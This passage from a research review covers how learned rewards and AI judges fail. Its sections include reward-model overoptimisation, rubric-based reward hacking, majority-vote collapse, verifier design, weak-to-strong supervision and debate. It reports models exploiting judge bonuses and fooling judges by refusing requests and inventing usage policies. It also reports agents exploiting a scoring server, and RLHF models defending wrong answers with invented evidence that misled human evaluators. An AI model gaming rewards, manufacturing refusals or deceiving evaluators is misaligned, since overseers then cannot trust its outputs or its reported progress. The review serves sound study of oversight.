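Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so designers could optimise against them for longer. More comparisons also helped, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original work found no clear law for the amount of data. Unlike in Pan and colleagues' traffic result, a larger language model did not overoptimise sooner, but the experiment compared only two sizes. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect on the gold score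 as stopping early.

The curves also suggest why fresh labels help. If developers refit the reward model on new labels *k* times on the way to distance *d*, the reinforcement learning formula predicts a gold score higher by β*d* ln *k*. This is a calculation rather than an experimental result, and it assumes that α and β stay the same each time.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge the main limitation of their curves, which cover the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from but not the gap between those labels and what people want. A person may label an answer as better only because it looks better. They also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

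### From human labels to principles and self-assessment

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic trained an assistant to be less harmful without any human labels for harm. Instead, a language model compared answers according to a short list of written principles. Anthropic wanted a way to supervise models whose abilities might come to match or exceed people's. It also wanted developers to be able to change the objective faster, by editing the list instead of collecting new labels. People still write the principles, but the judge model's comparisons determine how they apply to each answer.

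Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used the same model as learner and judge. The model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, and trains on pairs of them to favour the one with the higher score. The improved model then repeats the process. They argue that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback. In their view, reward models trained on human preferences may be limited by human ability, and a frozen reward model cannot improve during training.

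After three rounds of training, Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, had improved at both following instructions and scoring answers. It beat several well-known systems of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard where a language model compares the answers. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) explains that the model first learns to follow instructions and evaluate answers from a small set of human-written examples. A later variant, meta-rewarding, also trains the model on its own evaluations.

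The claim that superhuman agents need superhuman feedback is too broad, since the only feedback AlphaGo needed was who had won. The claim is more convincing for tasks such as writing a long policy analysis, which nobody can check exactly and where a judge may miss what makes one answer better. But three rounds of training at a level people could still assess do not show that a model's self-assessment becomes superhuman. The model's scores also depend on what it has already learned, so a consistent error in how it judges quality could survive every round.

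### Rubrics

A judge asked for a single score has to decide what matters. A rubric divides the assessment into separate criteria, which a model can also write. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model receives a question and a good reference answer and writes a list of weighted criteria, marking each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge model then checks a new answer against the list.

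Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual way to turn the verdicts into a reward:

$$R = \frac{\text{weight of good features present} + \text{weight of bad features absent}}{\text{total weight}}.$$

Suppose a rubric for a question about a child's fever gives 5 points for the right dose of medicine, 3 for warning signs, 3 for not recommending aspirin and 1 for clarity. An unclear answer that meets the other three criteria earns 11 of 12 points, or 0.92. Adding a false claim about vaccines would not change the score, because no criterion covers it (own example).

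*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a rubric of explicit criteria makes a reward easier to interpret and harder to game. Rubrics can also supplement exact checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is correct. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the model that writes the rubrics alongside the model that answers, and averages each answer's score over several rubrics. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) notes that such methods still depend on the quality of their criteria.

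Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI separated errors in applying a rubric from errors in the rubric itself. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions. The judge was the cheap GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A reference panel of three frontier models marked the same answers against the same rubrics but did not influence training.

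Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

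Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. They credited an answer for meeting half of a two-part criterion, for a claim it only implied, or for being on roughly the right topic.

Training with the stronger judge did not correct the flaws in the rubrics. Judges that used the rubrics still preferred the trained model, while judges without rubrics preferred the original one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns this kind of failure, in which optimisation sacrifices attributes that the proxy leaves out. All of this evidence comes from model judges, although the panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

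The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same model without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the judge's score kept rising.

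### What models learn to exploit

Some judges accept answers with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges that decide whether an answer is correct, and found that a lone colon or an opening such as "Thought process:" could be marked correct. The researchers then trained judges to resist such strings. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, still judged ordinary answers more accurately than GPT-4o. However, training against known tricks does not cover tricks that a model has yet to find.

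Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a weakness in a judge to test whether a model would find it. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as certain words, a particular format, a blessing or self-praise. They tried four features on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health advice.

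In six of the eight settings, the model learned to collect the bonus. The total reward kept rising, while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478, and tended to happen sooner when the feature already appeared more often in good answers. The researchers suspect that in the other two settings the feature was too rare for the model to discover in time.

The damage varied with the type of bonus. The starting model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a bonus raised this to 47.4. Training with a bonus for certain words raised it only to 44.4, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by a language model, some of the affected models lost little or nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest that the tricks may also raise the scores that this judge gives.

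*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a weakness that nobody had planted in the judge. An automatic optimiser raised an agent's score from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by matching keywords that the judge favoured, with no real gain in precision. The researchers also tried to improve a judge of code quality by rewriting its rubric, but four rounds of rewriting did not improve its agreement with expert labels for 54 software projects. The only improvement came from fixing the order in which the judge wrote its output.

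A judge that reasons before it scores might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this by repeating the 2022 design with newer models. They used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. After training, the two kinds agreed with the gold judge about equally well on a fixed set of answers.

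The two kinds of judge produced different results when they supplied the rewards. Models trained with the immediate judges followed the old pattern, in which the gold score rises and then falls. Models trained with the reasoning judges reached very high gold scores.

Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the model trained with reasoning judges had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add an assessment declaring the refusal appropriate. The gold judge scored these answers highly, even though its instructions already included a rule against such manipulation. The reasoning judges had therefore solved the problem only by the measure used in the 2022 experiment. The same strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for Arena-Hard, where a model with 8 billion parameters won about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons against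 Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The small judges needed the gold judge's written reasoning for this training to work, so they may have learned its blind spots along with its standard. Comparing a small judge with the gold judge can therefore show where they disagree, but not where both are wrong.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using tasks with an exact verifier. The researchers trained a model on weakened versions of the verifier and scored every attempt with the exact one. The model exploited weakened verifiers that approved attempts too readily. With one such verifier, the model ended every repeated run with less true reward than a model trained on exact rewards, and the loss was statistically significant in most runs. A second such verifier did even more harm.

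### Confidence and majority votes

A model can also produce a reward without a separate judge or rubric. For example, it can write many solutions to a mathematics problem and reward those that reach the most common answer. Another method rewards answers in which the model is confident. Both methods assume that the model tends to be right when its answers agree or when it is confident.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show what happens when this assumption fails. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives its most common answer. A complete update on the majority-vote reward multiplies the odds of that answer by some factor *c*, which depends on how strongly training penalises change:

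$$p' = \frac{c\,p}{c\,p + 1 - p}.$$

Suppose the model gives one wrong answer 40 percent of the time, the right answer 35 percent and another wrong answer 25 percent. With *c* = 3, the most common answer's share rises to 67, 86 and then 95 percent over three complete updates, while the right answer's share falls to 19, 8 and then 3 percent (own example). Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. If the right answer had been the most common, the same process would have made the model more reliable. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result.

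In experiments with a small model on competition mathematics, using majority voting as the reward at first matched or beat training on the correct answers. Later, the model's answers to each problem agreed more and more often while its accuracy fell. This collapse came after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings the researchers found. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability, and rewarding low uncertainty led to repetition.

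He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a confidence reward. For 22 of them, the model only became more certain of the answer it already preferred. This supports the view that such training mostly brings out what the model already knows. Training on problems where the highest-scoring answers were mostly wrong still corrected the model's answers to two other problems. Bringing out existing knowledge can therefore be useful, and the researchers found this kind of training safer on small sets of problems.

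Wrong answers appear to cause the collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), removing the wrong majority answers from training kept performance stable. But this requires knowing which answers are wrong, so the result helps explain the collapse more than it helps prevent it.

Recent work explains why wrong votes sometimes do little harm. An error on one problem pushes the model in a direction specific to that problem, and these pushes may largely cancel across a large batch. An error common to many problems, such as a preference for a particular value, accumulates instead. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) therefore examines whether the errors in a batch share a component, rather than how many votes are wrong. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) found that removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back.

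Studies disagree about whether collapse is inevitable. He et al. conclude that their settings affected only when collapse happened, not whether it did, while *Collective Dynamics* reports that models that start out confident never collapse, even when trained for much longer. Avoiding collapse does not correct a confident model on problems where its usual answer is wrong.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the checking of checkers

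Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek built a system that judges mathematical proofs and learns to write them (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025). Rewarding correct final answers was not enough, because a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and many problems ask for a proof instead of a number.

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs as 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The researchers trained a verifier to write an analysis of each proof and give it a score. The reward was 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, where *s* was the mathematician's score and *s′* was the verifier's.

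With this reward, a verifier could earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invented the flaw it reported. The researchers therefore had mathematicians score the verifier's analyses as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the verifier's score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so inventing a flaw could reduce the reward to zero.

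After this change, the average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The ratings came from the meta-verifier that had supplied part of the reward, so a rise was expected, and they are weaker evidence than fresh ratings from mathematicians would be.

The prover, which writes the proofs, must also assess its own work. Provided the output has the right format, its reward is

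$$R = 0.76 \times \text{proof score} + 0.24 \times \text{accuracy of self-score} \times \text{quality of self-analysis}.$$

The table shows the result when the self-analysis gets the highest possible quality rating (own calculation).

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

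The prover always gets more reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and still more for fixing it, so the reward encourages it to look for errors before it finishes.

As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. The researchers automated the labelling by running the verifier many times on each proof. If enough runs gave the same lowest score and the meta-verifier confirmed their objections, the proof received that score. If no objection survived, the proof received a 1. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling completely, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

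Repeated checking can find subtle errors. If one run has a 20 percent chance of noticing a flaw, 64 independent runs will all miss it less than once in a million times. But the runs all come from one model, so if it never recognises a certain kind of flaw, all 64 will miss it (own example). The meta-verifier would not help, because it only checks objections that the verifier has raised. The flawed proof would then enter the training data with a score of 1, and models readily exploit this kind of mistaken approval.

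The system nevertheless did very well when mathematicians marked its work. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a large search that repeatedly revised and checked its proofs. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. These results are much stronger evidence of its ability than a high score from its own verifier.

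The system still relied on human labels at several points. Mathematicians scored the first proofs and analyses, checked the automatic labels and marked the final results. The researchers also wrote the rubrics for proofs and for analyses. The system saved people the work of applying the standard to ever more proofs. This worked partly because mathematicians largely agree on what a valid proof is. Such labels would be much harder to supply for a good life or a fair tax.

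The prover outscored human contestants on the Putnam, but this does not show that the verifier has better judgement than experts, because the quality checks, like Cardenoso and Caarls's test of their analysers, counted agreement with people as success. Disagreements would be easier to settle here, since experts can recheck the step where the verifier reports a gap.

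## Experiments in which the learner knows more than its supervisor

An experiment that measures success by agreement with people cannot show that a model judges better than they do. Some researchers therefore deliberately use a limited supervisor, such as a weak game player, a small model or a hurried reader, and score the learner against correct answers that the supervisor does not have.

### Learning from ranked demonstrations

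Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator chose well, so an agent that maximises the inferred reward performs about as well as the demonstrator and repeats its mistakes. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) describes T-REX, a method intended to outperform the demonstrator. As well as the demonstrations, T-REX needs a ranking of them from worst to best. A neural network learns a reward from the ranking, with the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used for the backflip, and an agent then maximises that reward.

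Ranking the demonstrations adds information that the demonstrations alone lack. For example, a reward of zero at every moment makes any demonstration optimal, but a single ranked pair rules out that reward.

Suppose three demonstrations of Breakout, a game about knocking out bricks with a ball, clear 5, 12 and 30 bricks and are ranked from worst to best. A reward for each brick fits this ranking and also places 200 bricks, a score no demonstration came close to, above 30. This works only if the trait that set the better demonstrations apart keeps improving the result beyond the best one. If three soups contain 1, 2 and 4 grams of salt and each tastes better than the last, the same reasoning would produce a reward for salt and an agent that makes soup far too salty (own examples).

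Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game, they took 12 demonstrations from partly trained agents, ranked them by true score, and hid the score display from the network. The table gives the true scores, and T-REX's are from the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
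| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games. In five of them, the learned reward also tracked the true score well beyond the range of the demonstrations. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games with no clear winner. In Q*bert, it tracked the score poorly, yet the agent scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration by repeatedly making an enemy jump off the edge of the board. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the learned reward captured the demonstrator's goal.

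Because the rankings came from the true scores, they contained no errors, and the agents exceeded only the demonstrators' play. Brown and colleagues also had online workers pick the better video in each pair, and used the majority choice. These choices matched the true order for 59 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Beam Rider, the agent did about as well as with perfect rankings, even though the workers' choices were right for only 63 percent of pairs. In Enduro, where they were right for 59 percent, it scored almost nothing.

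The Beam Rider result suggests that a learned reward can be more accurate than the judgements it was trained on. This presumably happened because many of the workers' mistakes followed no pattern that the network could learn.

### Averaging out mistakes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied the same effect in a model that only imitates. They trained small language models on the written moves of human chess games, without giving them the rules or the board positions. For each model, they used only games between players below a certain rating. When the limit was 1000 or 1300, the model reached a rating of about 1500.

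Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that copies the players' moves in exactly their proportions never achieves a better average result than the best player it learned from. To exceed the players, the model must favour its most probable move, which researchers arrange by lowering a setting called the temperature. At a temperature near zero, the model in effect takes a majority vote among the players.

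For example, suppose players choose the best move in some position 40 percent of the time and each of six worse moves 10 percent of the time. A model that copies their choices exactly also finds the best move 40 percent of the time, but a model that always plays their most common move finds it every time. If 60 percent of the players made the same mistake instead, this second model would make it every time (own example).

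Against a chess engine at its lowest level, reducing the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in a small number of positions. This fits the idea that voting removes occasional blunders at important moments.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' choices vary less, so their remaining mistakes are more often shared. In positions common enough to measure, the moves in this model's training games did vary less than those in the other two sets. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their results show only the removal of errors and give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

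### Strong models with weak supervisors

A model may also know things that its supervisor does not. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether training on a weak supervisor's labels can bring this knowledge out. They had in mind a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which nobody could reliably check. Since they had no such assistant, they let a small model play the part of the human:

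1. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task. This is the weak supervisor, and it then labelled new examples, making some mistakes.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

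$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the ceiling is 80 percent, and the student reaches 70 percent, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would recover none of it.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. The tasks were 22 language benchmarks, chess puzzles, and predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people had preferred. The last task, reward modelling, matters most for learned objectives.

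| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | Most successful improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Over 20 percent even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50 percent for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers raised the median from about 25 to nearly 80 percent for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and over 40 percent in some cases where the two models were close in size | Training models of intermediate size in turn, each labelling for the next |
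| Reward modelling | Usually about 10 percent, and almost never over 20 percent | Training the student on the text of the answers first, without the preferences, added about 10 to 20 points |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, but only slightly in reward modelling. For example, if the supervisor's accuracy were 60 percent and the ceiling were 80 percent, recovering a tenth of the gap would bring the student to 62 percent. Using intermediate models did not help on this task. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

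Even complete success here would not have shown that the student judged better than people, because the "correct" labels were human preferences. A student that recovered the whole gap would have predicted people's choices only as well as a model trained directly on those choices. Burns and colleagues also did not train a language model against the student's scores, so it remained unclear how soon overoptimisation would set in.

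Part of the difficulty was that students learned their supervisors' errors. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have helped, but finding the peak exactly requires the correct labels. Larger students, however, copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones.

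This last result may not carry over to human supervisors. Burns and colleagues point out that a model trained on human writing will be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes, whereas their students had little practice at imitating small models. They also note that the students had probably read human answers to similar questions during pretraining, so knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to bring out. As a partial check, they used an old image classifier to supervise newer image models pretrained without labels, and these students did far better than their supervisor.

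### Later results with weak supervisors

More recent work has improved the results for preferences. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a model with 125 million parameters to label preferences for a model about ten times as large. On a measure based on a "gold" reward, the larger model averaged 66.7 percent when it learned from all the small model's labels and 65.7 percent when it learned from human labels. Using only the 30 percent of labels about which the small model was most confident raised the average to 70.0 percent. Selecting better labels can evidently matter more than where they come from, but the apparent advantage over human labels depends on how reliable the gold reward is.

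*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) trains a pretrained model without a supervisor. In its method, Internal Coherence Maximization, the model generates its own labels and is trained on a set of them that fit together. On tests of mathematics, truthfulness and reward modelling, the method matched training on the correct labels and beat training on labels from crowd workers. The researchers also used it to train a reward model, which they then used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant did as well on average as one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

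This is some of the best evidence that a learned reward can judge better than the people who would otherwise have labelled the data. But the comparison is with crowd workers, whose mistakes careful labellers can identify. A model's labels can also be consistent with each other but wrong, and training on them would then strengthen the error, as majority voting did in the mathematics experiments.

Weak supervision can also help agents that act over many steps. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) trained strong models on a weak model's attempts at tasks such as online shopping. The strong models consistently outperformed the weak ones and recovered up to 39.4 percent of the performance of a model trained on expert demonstrations.

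Improvements on familiar data may not carry over to other data, however, as the title of *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) indicates. The paper examines reward models trained by weak supervisors and then applied to different kinds of preferences. It separates the loss caused by the weak labels from the loss that occurs in the new setting even with correct labels.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment in which a student model with about 4 billion parameters learned from a teacher with half a billion. Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and, on a set of chat data, recovered 23 percent of the performance gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct labels. Claude agents then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97 percent. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers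 on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production.

The agents had a server that scored their ideas by the gap recovered, which nobody can calculate without correct answers. In its technical account, Anthropic reports that the agents also exploited the scoring in ways the researchers had not expected. Anthropic concludes that the main bottleneck in such research is now designing evaluations rather than generating ideas.

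### Training on human approval

The supervisors in these experiments labelled their examples once, and the examples had not been optimized to mislead them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, people judged answers from a model trained to win approval. "RLHF" stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on a reward model of people's preferences.

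In the first task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. People experienced in careful reading had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the second task, the model wrote a program. Students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run their own tests. People without a time limit had already established the correct answers and written the full test suites.

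For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one that learned from careful human evaluations of similar arguments and one that learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests. This reward agreed with individual evaluators almost as well as they agreed with one another.

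Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the answers were right. The table gives the evaluators' error rates before and after training, in percent. The last two columns cover questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | All errors, before | All errors, after | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
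| Questions, evaluations of similar arguments | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

With the first reward, people did worse than chance. Lack of effort does not explain this, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after training.

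The trained model defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Before training, it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which readers easily noticed. After training, its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, though they could fail more of the full test suite than the earlier programs had.

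In the experiments with rubrics, people could have read the answers and noticed the trick. Here the evaluators were deceived, so a developer who checked a few answers by hand might also have thought the model had improved. Training on the true reward did raise accuracy, and the model then misled people much less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the gap between approval and correctness caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

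Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but hardly better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model.

The models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators had limited time. More time or better tools would probably have exposed many of the mistakes. But developers who want to supervise superhuman systems expect their evaluators to be at a disadvantage, so the main question is whether some form of assistance can make up for that disadvantage.

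### Helping the judge

The obvious way to help the judge is to provide a model to consult. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable assistant. Together, the people and the assistant did substantially better than either did alone. "Scalable oversight" is the usual name for methods of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors.

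This kind of help becomes risky when the assistant is trying to persuade. Researchers test this with a procedure called consultancy, in which an expert consultant argues for a single answer, which is right half the time. In an experiment described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed with consultants more often as the consultants became stronger, and so became less accurate.

Debate gives each answer an advocate. The theorems on debate assume a judge who answers the small final questions correctly, and experiments can test how real judges perform. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that more persuasive debaters led judges to the truth more often, the opposite of the trend in consultancy. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker models to judge stronger ones. When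 the consultant's side was assigned at random, debate beat consultancy on every task tested, including mathematics, coding and logic.

Outperforming consultancy is weak evidence that debate helps, because a consultant who argues for the wrong answer can leave a judge worse off than no help at all. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) therefore measured people's judgements of claims about COVID-19 before and after they received help. Among people whose views matched the scientific consensus, debate raised accuracy from 64.2 to 71.1 percent, while consultancy lowered it from 63.4 to 55.9 percent. Debate also raised sceptical judges' accuracy from 62.0 to 69.0 percent, so it can help people who start with an unfavourable view of the evidence, at least on questions of fact.

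The most recent results are less favourable when the judge is a model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also recorded judges' beliefs beforehand, so that prior knowledge would not be mistaken for an effect of the debate. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a statistically significant gain. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, but that difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 1.0). Weaker language models showed no comparable gain in most settings, and the effect of debate on them ranged from a significant improvement to a loss of accuracy.

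This matters for learned objectives because training needs far more judgements than people can supply, so a model would usually have to judge the debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests this use. A weak judge sees a problem, a stronger model's proposed answer and a critic's argument about that answer, and the judge's verdict becomes a reward label. According to the paper's title, debate helps, which agrees with some of the settings in the other study but not most. The paper also describes earlier work that compared several methods of oversight in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability, but every method worked less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

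On this evidence, help has raised judges' accuracy most reliably when the judge was a person who heard both sides. A single adviser helps only to the extent that it is honest or the judge can catch its mistakes. When the judge is a weaker model, debate improves accuracy in some settings and reduces it in others.

### The missing answer key

All of these experiments needed known correct answers to score against. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their results against the correct labels many times while developing their methods, although they held back some tasks and their largest model. Developers supervising a superhuman system could not make such checks. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues more generally that people cannot easily verify an oversight method on tasks that, by definition, they struggle to evaluate.

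Researchers can try to get around this by choosing questions that are too hard for the supervisor but not for an expert. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the supervisors were hurried readers, and other people had answered the same questions without a time limit. If a method helps the hurried readers reach the same answers as those people, it might also help experts with questions beyond their own ability.

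That step assumes that experts' mistakes resemble those of hurried readers. Hurried readers often make careless mistakes, which more time or a second opinion would correct. Mistakes that experts share may come from a wrong theory or a missing concept, which more reading would not correct. If the answer key contains such a mistake, a learner that avoids it scores lower. Chess and Atari games do not have this problem because their rules determine the score, however badly people play.

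Values have no such rules. Researchers could train a small model on the opinions of factory owners in 1820, use it to supervise a large one, and see whether the large model came to object to child labour. If it did, they would call this a success because they already object to child labour. If it also objected to something the researchers consider proper, they would count that as an error.

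## What systems trained at scale have shown

Unlike researchers running experiments, developers of large systems seldom train a second copy on a different objective for comparison. Their systems still show how much human input was needed before a machine outperformed people, and what happened when a reward was flawed. Both depend a good deal on where the objective came from.

### Three games

The rules of a game already define winning, so games come closest to having an objective that nobody has to design. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, looks at the rewards behind three well-known successes. AlphaGo's reward was the simplest, at 0 for every step until the game ended, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

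Even this reward required a choice of scoring rules. Go players usually agree on when a game is over and which stones are lost, but a program needs rules that can score any game. DeepMind used the Tromp–Taylor rules, which do this and differ from other rule sets only in rare cases.

Dota 2 is a computer game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in 2019, learned from a weighted sum of several signals in the game. Dota experts chose the signals and weights at the start of the project and changed them only a few times afterwards. They relied on both their own sense of what mattered and the results of experiments.

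OpenAI also trained an agent using only wins and losses as the reward. It learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress levelled off somewhat in the middle of training. The game's length explains much of the difficulty. For illustration, if a game lasts 20,000 steps and the discount factor is 0.999, a win worth 1 point at the end is worth about two billionths of a point at the start. The experts' signals gave the agent feedback much sooner, but they carried the usual risk of creating loopholes.

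The comparison suggests that the experts' knowledge mainly saved time. It does not show whether the simpler reward would eventually have produced an equally strong team.

The reward for the racing game Gran Turismo needed more revision. Sony AI's agent, which beat champion players, earned points for progressing quickly around the track and lost them for leaving the track, hitting a wall or losing grip. When the researchers watched it race, they found it would follow a fast opponent without trying to pass, because it could collect a large reward that way without risking a collision.

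Sony's researchers gave their racing agent a reward for passing other cars, which can change whether an agent tries to overtake. In a made-up example, following the car in front is worth 5,000 points over the rest of a race. An attempt to pass is worth 5,100 points if it succeeds, but one attempt in twenty ends in a crash that leaves only 2,500. The expected value of an attempt is 4,970, so the agent stays behind. A bonus of 100 points for passing raises this to 5,065, so the agent overtakes. The researchers also wanted their agent to respect the rules of sportsmanship, which they describe as important but underspecified, so the race result could not have been the whole objective.

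All three systems outplayed the best people, but the human work of designing their rewards ranged from choosing a scoring rule to making a long series of revisions. Sony's researchers say they spent a lot of time working out what to change to get superhuman performance. They could do this because anyone who knows racing can see that something is wrong with a car that never overtakes.

Mathewson argues that researchers should stop writing rewards by hand, because the method won't scale to the variety of real-world tasks. But he still expects rewards to come from people, and wants better ways to turn their preferences into numbers.

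### Proofs that a machine can check

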